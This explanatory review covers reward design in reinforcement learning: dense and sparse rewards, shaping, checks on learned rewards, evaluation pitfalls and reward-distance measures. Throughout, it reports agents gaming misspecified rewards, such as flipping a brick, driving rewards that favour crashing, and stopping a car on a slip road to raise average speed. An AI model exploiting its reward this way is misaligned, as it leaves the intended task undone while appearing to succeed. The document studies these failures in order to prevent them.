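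If the reward has no term for the waist, the waist's angle depends only on its effect on the other terms. If each extra degree of twist helps balance slightly, the best angle is the largest one the joint allows. A quadratic penalty μ(q − q₀)², where q is the angle and q₀ the rest position, has a slope of 2μ(q_max − q₀) at the limit q_max. The waist moves off the limit once this slope exceeds the reward gained per unit of twist from better balance.

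The difference in reward is weak evidence by itself, because the two policies trained on different sums of terms. The fall rates can be compared directly, and the twisted robot fell less often. Anyone who chose between the policies by fall rate would have picked the wrong one, because the designer wanted the robot to face forward and neither the reward nor the fall rate measured that.

In the final version, the robot receives a target waist angle q* and a reward of exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²), where q is the actual angle and both are in radians. This term is also flat near its maximum. In a replay, the robot kept its waist between 28° and 36° when the target was 34°, and by this formula a 6° error still earns 0.76.

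Bora worked alone and in simulation, using a single random seed and one policy that grew through four stages of training, and found faults in some of the study's own tests. The measurements therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. The argument about drift does not depend on the measurements, and it applies to any reward that combines a smooth tracking term with other incentives.

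### The brick that turned over

Manipulation tasks usually have stages, and designers often reward each one. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the agent received a reward of 1 only for stacked bricks, it did not learn the task. With an added reward of 0.25 for a grasp, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With another 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but still did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only when the reward also increased smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

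The researchers ran into three failures while designing these terms. Some agents learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Others held on to the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Others flipped the brick over, because the program counted a grasp when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table and at one point measured this height from the wrong part of the brick.

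*Specification gaming* (Google DeepMind, 2020) made the flipped brick a well-known example by describing an agent rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply under the LessWrong version of the post points out that the agent actually received a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Turning the brick over therefore earned as much reward as lifting it, and was much easier.

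The agent that kept holding the brick shows how a dense reward can fail even when its best policy is right. If the agent collects these rewards at every step, holding the brick for 100 steps earns 25, while losing the grasping reward for 10 steps and then keeping the bricks stacked for 90 earns 90. But an agent that explores by making small changes to its behaviour loses the grasping reward before it ever receives the larger reward for stacking.

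### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

In the brick task, the designers knew which reward terms were guidance because success was clearly defined. Driving has no agreed definition of success, so guidance can become part of the objective unnoticed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that train driving agents by reinforcement learning, and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. Some rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, or penalised changing lanes. These are rules of thumb that a good driver sometimes breaks, for example by changing lanes to keep away from an erratic car.

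Knox and colleagues examined 10 of the papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors, and found that 8 used shaping. None of the 8 explained which terms were shaping and which were the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those reported that its car did not take the best line through bends, because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

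The review also tests reward functions without training an agent. It compares two cars, one that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the 9 reward functions described in enough detail for the calculation, 7 scored the crash higher. This happens easily when the reward is a sum of progress and collision terms. With 1 point per metre and a penalty of 100 for a collision, a crash halfway along a 1 km route scores 500 − 100 = 400, while the parked car scores 0.

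A further test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0. The two options are then equal when 90% of trips succeed, so the reward favours driving for any car that completes more than nine trips per crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for 9 rewards and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest reward would favour driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the 9 belongs to a racing game, where this comparison doesn't apply.

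A severe collision penalty can teach a bad driver to stop moving, which gives designers a reason to set a lenient one. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the distortion is temporary. They also found that all 8 research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their agent drove well. Most of the 8 papers that used reward shaping then evaluated the car on measures other than its return. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the reward or incomplete learning caused a collision.

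Summed rewards can also be hard to optimise. *CaRL* (2025) found that PPO failed to optimise a popular summed driving reward when each update used more data. The paper's replacement reward is based mainly on the share of the route completed, and infractions either end the episode or multiply that share by a factor below 1. Because the penalty is multiplied, a car can't make up for an infraction by collecting points elsewhere. Agents trained with this reward on up to 500 million samples outperformed other reinforcement learning methods by a large margin on one benchmark. But unless such a reward also subtracts something for a crash, a car that crashes halfway still gets more reward than a parked one.

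### Dense and sparse rewards on the same tasks

These failures could be a reason to train directly on success instead. Two studies each compared dense and sparse rewards on a single set of tasks. Their results differed, mainly because their tasks differ in how easily an untrained agent can succeed by chance.

In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as placing a banana on a cracker box. For each task, they ran PPO twice for about three million steps and changed only the reward. The dense reward rises through the stages of the task, with up to 1.2 points for approaching the object, 5 to 5.9 for lifting it, and 10 for success. The sparse reward is 1 if the task is complete at the last step and 0 otherwise. To help learning in both runs, 40% of training episodes started partway through the task, with the hand above the object, holding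 it, or holding it over the goal.

Agents trained on the dense reward and agents trained on the sparse reward both failed all 128 test attempts on every task. But the dense-reward agents learned to reach the object in all four tasks, and in 119 of 128 attempts they lifted the banana and held it up. The sparse-reward agents didn't reach the object in any task. An agent that holds the banana in the air without completing the task collects more than half of the maximum dense reward per step, before penalties.

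The tasks were feasible, since a policy trained to imitate 3,000 demonstrations by a scripted expert, some with added noise, succeeded in 91.0% of attempts on average. Three million steps is a short training run for PPO on such tasks, and each combination of task and reward was run only once. The experiment shows which reward helps an agent start learning, but not which would produce the better policy after longer training.

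*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had found the opposite ranking on easier tasks. A simulated two-joint arm had to bring its fingertip to a target. The dense version penalised the distance to the target, gave 1 for each step inside it, and always ran for 1,000 steps. The "minimum-time" version gave −1 on every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped. Until the agent succeeds, this constant reward is as uninformative as a sparse one.

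The agents with the dense reward learned faster and more steadily. By the end of training, however, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. Each result averages 30 runs. The dense-reward agents also had trouble slowing down at the target.

Time pressure can't be the whole explanation. Under the dense reward, each step outside the target earns at least 1 less than a step inside it, so the best policy for that reward also reaches the target quickly. When Vasan and colleagues scored every agent on the dense reward, the minimum-time agents matched the dense-reward agents in the easy version and beat them in the hard one, so the dense-reward agents had not found the best policy for their own reward.

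The way episodes end may have contributed. A dense agent that reaches the target early stays there for the rest of its 1,000 steps, so it gathers little new experience of approaching. A minimum-time episode ends at the target, and the next one starts with a new approach. Because the episodes end differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The main result for choosing between a shaped and a sparse reward is a test that requires no training. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, hit the target in 20,000 steps, and this count predicted how well the agent would learn. They suggest that 10 hits are enough, which with their settings would mean that about one training update in eight included a success. The time limit on each attempt affects the count, because a longer attempt gives the agent more time to find the target but can also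 leave it stuck somewhere useless. On one real robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, compared with about 8 for a limit of 30 seconds.

They then trained four real robots from camera images using only the minimum-time reward. All four learned their tasks with about 1 to 4.5 hours of robot experience. On the two robot arms, these policies were only slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward, but stayed on the target longer.

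The test also explains the failures in *Support2Sim*. Random movement sometimes brings a fingertip to a target, but it almost never grasps a banana, carries it to a box and releases it without knocking anything over. Where chance successes are common enough, a sparse reward may only slow training. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Over five runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with −1 per step and 100 for success than with a dense reward, but its final performance was the same.

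Designers can also add a dense signal to a sparse reward and limit its total. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate from video how far a robot arm has got with its task, from 0 to 1. After every five steps, the agent receives this estimate multiplied by 5/T, where T is the maximum episode length. These rewards add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for completing the task, so, ignoring discounting, an agent that never finishes can't receive more than one that does. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, success rates matched or exceeded those from the sparse reward alone. The agent's starting policy had already been trained with supervision on these tasks, so the sparse reward was not hard for it to learn from.

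### Two dense rewards for one benchmark

Changing the dense reward can change which method looks best, even when the success measure stays the same. Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks that B-Pref draws on, has had two versions of its dense reward. The second replaced the first without proper documentation, and later papers compared scores from both. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several methods on each version.

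The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three methods that train one policy on many tasks at once. The "published" rows come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Tasks and reward | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| 10 tasks, old reward | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, new reward | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
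| 50 tasks, old reward | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, new reward | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published comparison on 10 tasks, Soft Modularization came last of three methods, 17 points behind MOORE, but its score came from the old reward and the other two scores came from the new one. With the new reward for all three, it was slightly ahead. The ranking on 50 tasks is less certain because McLean and colleagues give 65.3% for MOORE with the new reward in one table and 72.0% in another.

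The two versions differ in scale and shape. The old rewards were all adapted from one reward for picking up and placing an object, which rises from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. For some of the other tasks, maximising the adapted reward never produced a high success rate. The new rewards run from 0 to 10 in every task. McLean and colleagues think this common scale is the main reason for the improvement, because the learners they tested had much smaller errors in their value estimates with the new rewards.

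The new rewards also combine their conditions differently. Each condition, such as "the gripper holds the object", has a value between 0 and 1. When two conditions must both hold, the reward combines their values a and b with the Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab). For values of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives about 0.10, while an average would give 0.5. An agent therefore can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on another, as it can with a weighted sum.

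The designers kept adding conditions to each new reward until PPO learned the task. PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Booth and colleagues warned about this trial-and-error process, which may favour PPO over other algorithms.

The effect of the reward version depends on the learner. In tests on unfamiliar tasks, MAML did about equally well with both versions, while RL², which receives the raw rewards as part of its input, did much worse with the old one. Changing the reward can therefore change how algorithms compare, even if some are unaffected.

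## Measuring the gap between the shaped score and the true objective

A low success rate doesn't show whether the dense reward, the reward model or the training caused it. A high success rate can also mislead if the test counts the wrong thing or the researchers kept the best of many results. The table lists checks in the order an experimenter would run them.

| When | Check | What a bad result suggests |
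|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score hand-written good and cheating policies on every measure | The dense reward or the teacher's labels favour cheating |
| Before training | Train a control agent on a zero or constant reward | The task doesn't test the reward |
| During training | Plot the learned reward, the dense return and the success rate together | The point where the curves part shows which step failed |
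| After training | Freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it | The reward model worked only alongside the first agent |
| After training | Retest the chosen policy on new episodes, without exploration noise | Luck or the test procedure produced the score |

### Scoring policies written by hand

In the cleaning world, Osei's two hand-written policies showed before any training that the sensor barely distinguished cleaning from hiding dirt. The same test works for any dense reward. The experimenter writes one policy that does the task, one that does nothing, and one for each exploit they can think of, then scores each policy on the true objective, the agent's discounted return, and the total that the teacher would compute for a clip. All three scores are necessary because they can rank the policies differently. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2, walking to the goal has a higher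 discounted return than looping, but looping has a higher total over a 30-step clip.

Knox and colleagues, who found that most driving rewards scored a crash above a parked car, turned such comparisons into a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault:

- it includes shaping with no guarantee of safety;
- it ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from nearly everyone;
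- it tolerates too much risk;
- it contains a loophole that agents learn to use.

The other four are warning signs, such as counting the same outcome twice, leaving one out, or describing the task incompletely. Of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount, termination conditions and time step length. A reader needs all of these to recompute a return.

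Their test for loopholes edits a recorded episode as little as possible to remove some undesirable behaviour. If the original scores higher than the edited version, the reward probably has a loophole. In the corridor, suppose the agent walks from cell 2 to cell 4, steps back once and then finishes. With the bonus of 0.2, this episode has an undiscounted total of 1.8, and the same episode without the step back has 1.6, so the teacher's total has a loophole. The discounted returns are 1.31 and 1.35, so the agent's own objective does not. The edit exposes the loophole in a five-step episode, while an endless loop needs 16 steps to overtake the direct walk.

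### Checking that the task needs the reward

An agent can solve some tasks even when trained on a meaningless reward, so success on them is weak evidence of reward learning. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. They replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. The table shows the resulting scores on four of the datasets, averaged over three runs. The "random" column gives the score of a policy that acts at random.

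| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Flow, merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |

The loss measures how much the true reward matters. It is

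(true − best of the other three) / (true − worst of the other three),

or zero if one of the others beats the true reward. For the maze, this is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%.

The algorithm in these runs copies the recorded actions when every reward is zero. This works well if the recordings show competent running, but in the maze the recorded agent travels to randomly chosen places, so copying it doesn't lead to any particular goal.

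Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets with a loss of about 20% or more for their later experiments. The evidence for including one of these, a kitchen task, is thin because its rounded score is 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward. On HalfCheetah medium, their learned rewards reached 103% of the true reward's score, but a constant reward reaches 97%, so the result is almost no evidence of the quality of the learned rewards.

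Agents that act in the environment need this control too. If episodes end when the robot falls, even a constant positive reward gives it an incentive to stay upright. An experimenter can train one agent on a constant reward and report its success rate alongside those of the other agents.

### Plotting the reward and the success rate together

During training, the experimenter tests the current policy at regular intervals and records its learned reward, return on the teacher's dense reward and success rate. If the learned reward rises while the dense return stalls, the agent is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. If both rise but the success rate doesn't, the dense reward may favour something other than finishing the task, or the agent may be partway through a multi-stage task. If none of them rises, the learning algorithm is the first thing to check.

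The learned reward has an arbitrary scale and offset, and the reward model keeps changing as new labels arrive, so a rising curve may reflect a change in the reward model rather than in the agent. Saving the episodes from every test and rescoring them all with the final reward model removes this problem.

The curves can also diverge suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, whose nine faulty proxies include the traffic rewards described earlier, trained agents with networks of very different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of these the fall was abrupt. In one of these four, a program controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway, where the true objective is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop it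 on the slip road, because the many cars on the motorway then never have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute, since the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

Longer training can lower the true reward, as a larger network can. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not lower the true reward there, but more training steps did, after an early period in which the proxy and true rewards rose together. A run at one network size and one length can therefore end just before the drop, so it is useful to repeat it with a larger network or more steps.

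A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards doesn't rule out a drop in the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* measured the correlation over 30 episodes, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was positive in nearly every case, including cases where the true reward fell. A correlation describes only the behaviour in the sampled episodes, and the harmful policy may behave differently from all of them.

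The same study tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. A detector that guessed would give a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one 50% of the time. The study's detectors did so 45% to 89% of the time, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. With a simulated teacher, the true score is usually available, and plotting it is much more reliable than using these detectors.

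### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

When an agent trains alongside a reward model, the model keeps changing, and its mistakes get corrected as they appear. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that the final reward model would be enough to train an agent on the task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the finished reward model, training a new agent on it from random starting weights, and scoring that agent on the true reward.

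Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a simulated teacher that chose between clips according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, keeping the number of labels fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. More training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse.

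McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because of which clips get labelled. An original agent with a large budget soon runs well, so nearly all the labelled clips show good running. The reward model learns to rank good running against slightly better running, but it is trained on few examples of the clumsy movements that are all a new agent produces at first. This is later evidence that more capable training can harm the true objective, although here the harm comes through the reward model and doesn't appear in the original agent's score.

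A new agent can also fail because of its own learning algorithm, even if the reward model is sound. Comparing it with agents trained directly on the teacher's dense reward, as described earlier, helps distinguish the two causes. In a second task, McKinney and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a near-optimal policy for each learned reward. The task was a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data left the reward there almost unconstrained, and some networks assigned high rewards to cells that should have had none. With a single network as the reward model, almost as many new policies did much worse than the original agent as did much better. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks' errors outside tended to cancel.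 The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so their scores would not have revealed the difference between the reward models.

Both tasks are simple, and the longer training that caused the trouble in HalfCheetah had no clear effect in the grid, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. When Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models in three Atari games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agents eventually reached high predicted scores but low actual ones. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) saw the pattern in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. In a maze where a policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2, the policies that AIRL trained along the way reached −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on the finished rewards reached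 −27.3 and −30.7.

A failed test may not matter if the aim is one good policy for the environment at hand, because the experimenter can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues point out that such a method has learned a policy from preferences, and that a claim to have learned a reward requires the frozen test.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward model is right either. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined a reward model for a grid world where the true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal block. The model had instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible. The two rules agree in training because the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by editing inputs by hand. When they deleted the goal from an input image,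 the model gave a reward near 1, and when they added a second goal, it gave a reward near 0 for reaching the first. New agents trained on this reward still did as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version of the world with two goals. They would fail in a world with an object that destroys goals, because the model would reward them for using it.

The Atari game Seaquest allows a similar shortcut. The on-screen score changes at the same moment as the reward, and the reward model relied mainly on the score's pixels. Blanking out the score before training a reward model on Atari removes the shortcut.

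### Choosing the sparse score

The main choice in defining a success rate is whether to count every episode that meets the goal condition at any step or only those that meet it at the last step. The first definition is more generous, increasingly so as episodes get longer. Suppose a flailing arm has an independent 1% chance of meeting the condition at each step. Over 200 steps, it meets the condition at least once in 87% of episodes but at the last step in only 1%.

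Checking success only at the last step can also mislead. Faust and colleagues' humanoid, which jumped and fell in a loop, would pass or fail a height test depending on when the episode stopped. Requiring the condition to hold for a fixed time, as with the cube that has to stay at its target height for two seconds, avoids both problems. Counting success at any moment suits tasks that end when the goal is met, such as reaching an exit.

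A success rate also ignores time. A penalty per step accounts for time, but an episode that ends early in a crash then receives only a small total penalty. It is clearer to report the success rate and the time to success separately. Each failed episode should count as taking the full time limit, since otherwise an agent that solves only the easy starting positions would look fast.

An average error can hide a failure. Bora trained the humanoid to lift one leg and raised the difficulty whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians. A miss by one joint during a fraction ρ of the movement adds only ρ/10 of its size to the average. With ρ = 0.3, even a miss of 8 radians, more than a full turn, would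 pass. A rule against falling didn't help, since the robot could stay upright by keeping both feet on the ground. Bora recommends testing the largest error among the joints that have to move, together with a physical sign of success, which here was that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton and reaches a minimum height.

The difficulty rose at all seven checks. Logging how often a test rejects an agent is an easy safeguard, because a test that has never rejected one has provided no information.

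The number of test episodes sets the precision. For a success rate p over n episodes, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±14 percentage points for 50 episodes, ±10 for 100 and ±3 for 1,000. Telling 80% from 85% reliably takes about 900 episodes per agent. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, and at exactly 0% or 100% it gives an interval of zero width. If none of n episodes succeeds, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, which is about 2.3% for the 0 out of 128 in the banana experiment.

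These intervals describe one trained agent. A claim about a training method needs an interval over separately trained agents, whose results often differ far more than these intervals suggest. Suppose five agents succeed in 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of 100 episodes each. Pooling the 500 episodes gives 60% ± 4, which is far too narrow. Treating the five agents as the sample gives a standard error of 24 points. Reducing that error requires training more agents rather than running more test episodes. If the method also generates the reward, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, each generated reward is one sample.

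### How the best run inflates a result

The highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true performance of the policy that produced it. Suppose training produces 30 checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) that all succeed half the time, and we test each one on 20 episodes. The highest score will be about 72% on average.

Yu and colleagues take such maxima at several levels in *ICPL*. They score each training run by its highest value among tests at fixed intervals, and each experiment with their own method by the best of its 30 agents. They then report the best of five experiments, so the final figure for their method is the best checkpoint from 150 training runs. A baseline experiment trains only one agent, so the figure for each baseline is the best checkpoint from five runs.

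Part of this is legitimate, because anyone using the method would also train 30 agents and keep the best. But the program picks the winner by the same score that the paper then reports, so any luck in that score stays in the result. Taking the best of five experiments adds more luck. If the experiments' scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On Ant, where the standard deviation is 1.69, the reported 12.04 is probably about 2 points above what a typical experiment would give.

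Selection can't explain the largest differences, such as 13.2 versus 0.05 consecutive successes on the ShadowHand task. It matters for close comparisons, especially between methods that train different numbers of agents. The comparison with the no-feedback version is fairer in this respect because that version also trains 30 agents per experiment.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and report its score on another, averaged over all runs. Reporting the last checkpoint's score as well shows whether performance collapsed late in training. Early stopping requires the same split between episodes.

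### Errors in the test itself

More test episodes reduce random error but don't correct systematic faults in the test. Bora found two such faults in the humanoid study.

During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the agent's actions to make it explore. In Bora's training log, the robot's foot reached 61–69% of its target height, but without the noise the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The noise moved the ankle targets by about 40°, compared with about 6° at the hips, and tipped the foot onto its toe. This raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. A larger sample would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Bora solved this by testing the policy without noise and counting height only while the foot carries almost no weight.

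The other fault came from starting all the simulated robots at the same moment. Bora pushed them after a fixed delay and counted the falls. A push of 0.5 m/s made 88% of the robots fall, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side made only 50% fall. Because walking is periodic, each push hit every robot at the same point in its stride, and the weak push happened to hit when the robots were easier to knock over. The test therefore measured the risk of falling at a single point in the stride, not the average risk over the whole stride.

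Bora then drew a separate random time for each push from a window of one second, which is longer than a step cycle. The fall rates now rose with the strength of the push:

| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

These figures combine pushes in four directions, so they can't be compared directly with the 88% and 50%. An apparent difference between the robot's left and right sides also disappeared.

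The way a test combines its results can introduce another error. One of Bora's programs reported the strongest push that caused no falls in the robots' best direction. Its result looked clean even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. A claim that a robot survives pushes from every side requires the result from the worst direction.

Training conditions can also change between two measurements. Bora's training raised the commanded speed to as much as 1.7 m/s as the robot improved, then restarted at 1.0 m/s in the next stage. The success rates in the two training logs come from different tasks, so comparing the stages requires a fixed set of test conditions.

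### Measuring the distance between two rewards

All the tests so far need a trained or hand-written policy. A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, which separates reward faults from training faults. It can compare the reward model with the teacher's dense reward to check the model's fit, or the dense reward with the sparse one to check the shaping.

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such changes. It first rewrites each reward R in a standard form:

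C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently at random. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term in the brackets cancels γΦ(s′), the second adds Φ(s) back, and the third removes the constants that remain. The standard form is therefore the same for every potential Φ.

To compute the distance, the experimenter samples a set of transitions, estimates C for both rewards on each one, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of values. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. An exact calculation needs every possible transition, so it is feasible only in small environments, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. For larger ones, Gleave and colleagues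 estimate the distance from samples. A rough estimate on their simplest control task took 17 seconds.

They tested whether EPIC predicts training results in the maze described above. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, measured on transitions from a random policy and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last column gives the true return of new policies trained on each reward, averaged over nine runs.

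| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, mixed data | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance to the true reward corresponded to a good return. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant point, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely visits that point, so Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards on random data, but its distance is large on the mixed data. The sampled transitions therefore have to cover the places that a trained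 agent might reach.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the other reward. The limit includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at a discount of 0.99. The loss must shrink to zero along with the distance, but the limit is usually too loose to predict the loss in a particular task.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's limit isn't relative to the range of returns available in the environment, so a small distance can still hide a loss that is large by that standard. Their own family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes the environment's dynamics into account. One version replaces each reward by

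c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ is the state that the action leads to. This is the advantage of the action for that policy. The method then scales both results to length 1 and measures the distance between them, from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

A STARC distance between two rewards bounds the loss on the first from switching to a policy that scores higher on the second. A small distance guarantees that no such switch loses much, and a large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a lot. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

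The corridor shows how to read such a distance. The table compares the sparse reward with versions that add a bonus for each step right. It uses V for a policy that moves left or right at random, and an agent that steps left from cell 0 stays there.

| Bonus | STARC distance from the sparse reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | Finish |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | Finish |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | Loop |

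Potential-based shaping would have a distance of 0. The distance for the bonuses rises smoothly, with no jump at about 0.268, where looping becomes the best policy. The distance covers every pair of policies, including pairs of poor ones, so it is better for ranking candidate rewards than for deciding whether one is safe.

Estimates in continuous environments are also rough. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version in Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. The true distance between the two rewards is 0, but they estimated about 0.9, probably because sampling noise always adds to the distance. They estimated 1.7 for the opposite reward and 1.4 for a random one, so the order was still right. Including an equivalent reward in every comparison, as they did, shows how much of a measured distance is noise.

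### When the sparse score is the poor proxy

A sparse score can leave out something that matters, just as a dense reward can, so Knox and colleagues' check for missing outcomes applies to both. They give the example of California, which requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Since drivers often take over to prevent a collision, cautious drivers can lower the distance per disengagement while raising the distance per collision. Reporting both figures gives a somewhat clearer picture of safety than either alone.

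The humanoid jump in Yu and colleagues' study is another example. A score based only on height off the ground would count the leg-lift as a success and the two-legged attempt the volunteer chose, which never left the ground, as a failure. According to Yu and colleagues, rewards that produce the leg-lift improve little in later rounds, whereas the volunteer's choice led to a jump with both legs.

Human judgment is not always more reliable than a computed score. Yu and colleagues left a robot dog out of their human trials because its task was to follow changing commands, and viewers could not tell from a video whether it was obeying them. Measured velocity error is the better score for that task. When people can judge a task by eye, watching a few episodes scored as successes is a quick way to find out what the score fails to measure.

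## Reducing the gap

Several remedies use the sparse score as the reward at the end of training, or use it to choose which dense reward to keep. Others limit how far the agent can optimize a dense reward, or treat that reward as a first guess and correct it. All of them require extra training or sacrifice some performance, and each fails under certain conditions.

### Fading the dense reward out

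The simplest remedy is to multiply the dense bonus by a weight that falls to zero during training, so that by the end the agent trains on the sparse reward alone. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.4 for each step right makes looping the best policy. Once the weight drops below about 0.67, finishing becomes the best policy again. The agent must then correct its value estimates, which still include the earlier, larger bonuses.

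Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, avoid this by keeping the bonus out of the reward. Their agent learns two sets of values. Q estimates the return from the true reward, and A estimates the return from the bonus alone. In each state, the agent usually picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) starts the weight ξ at 1 and lowers it by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0, where C is a constant that the experimenter chooses. From then on, the agent acts only on the true reward.

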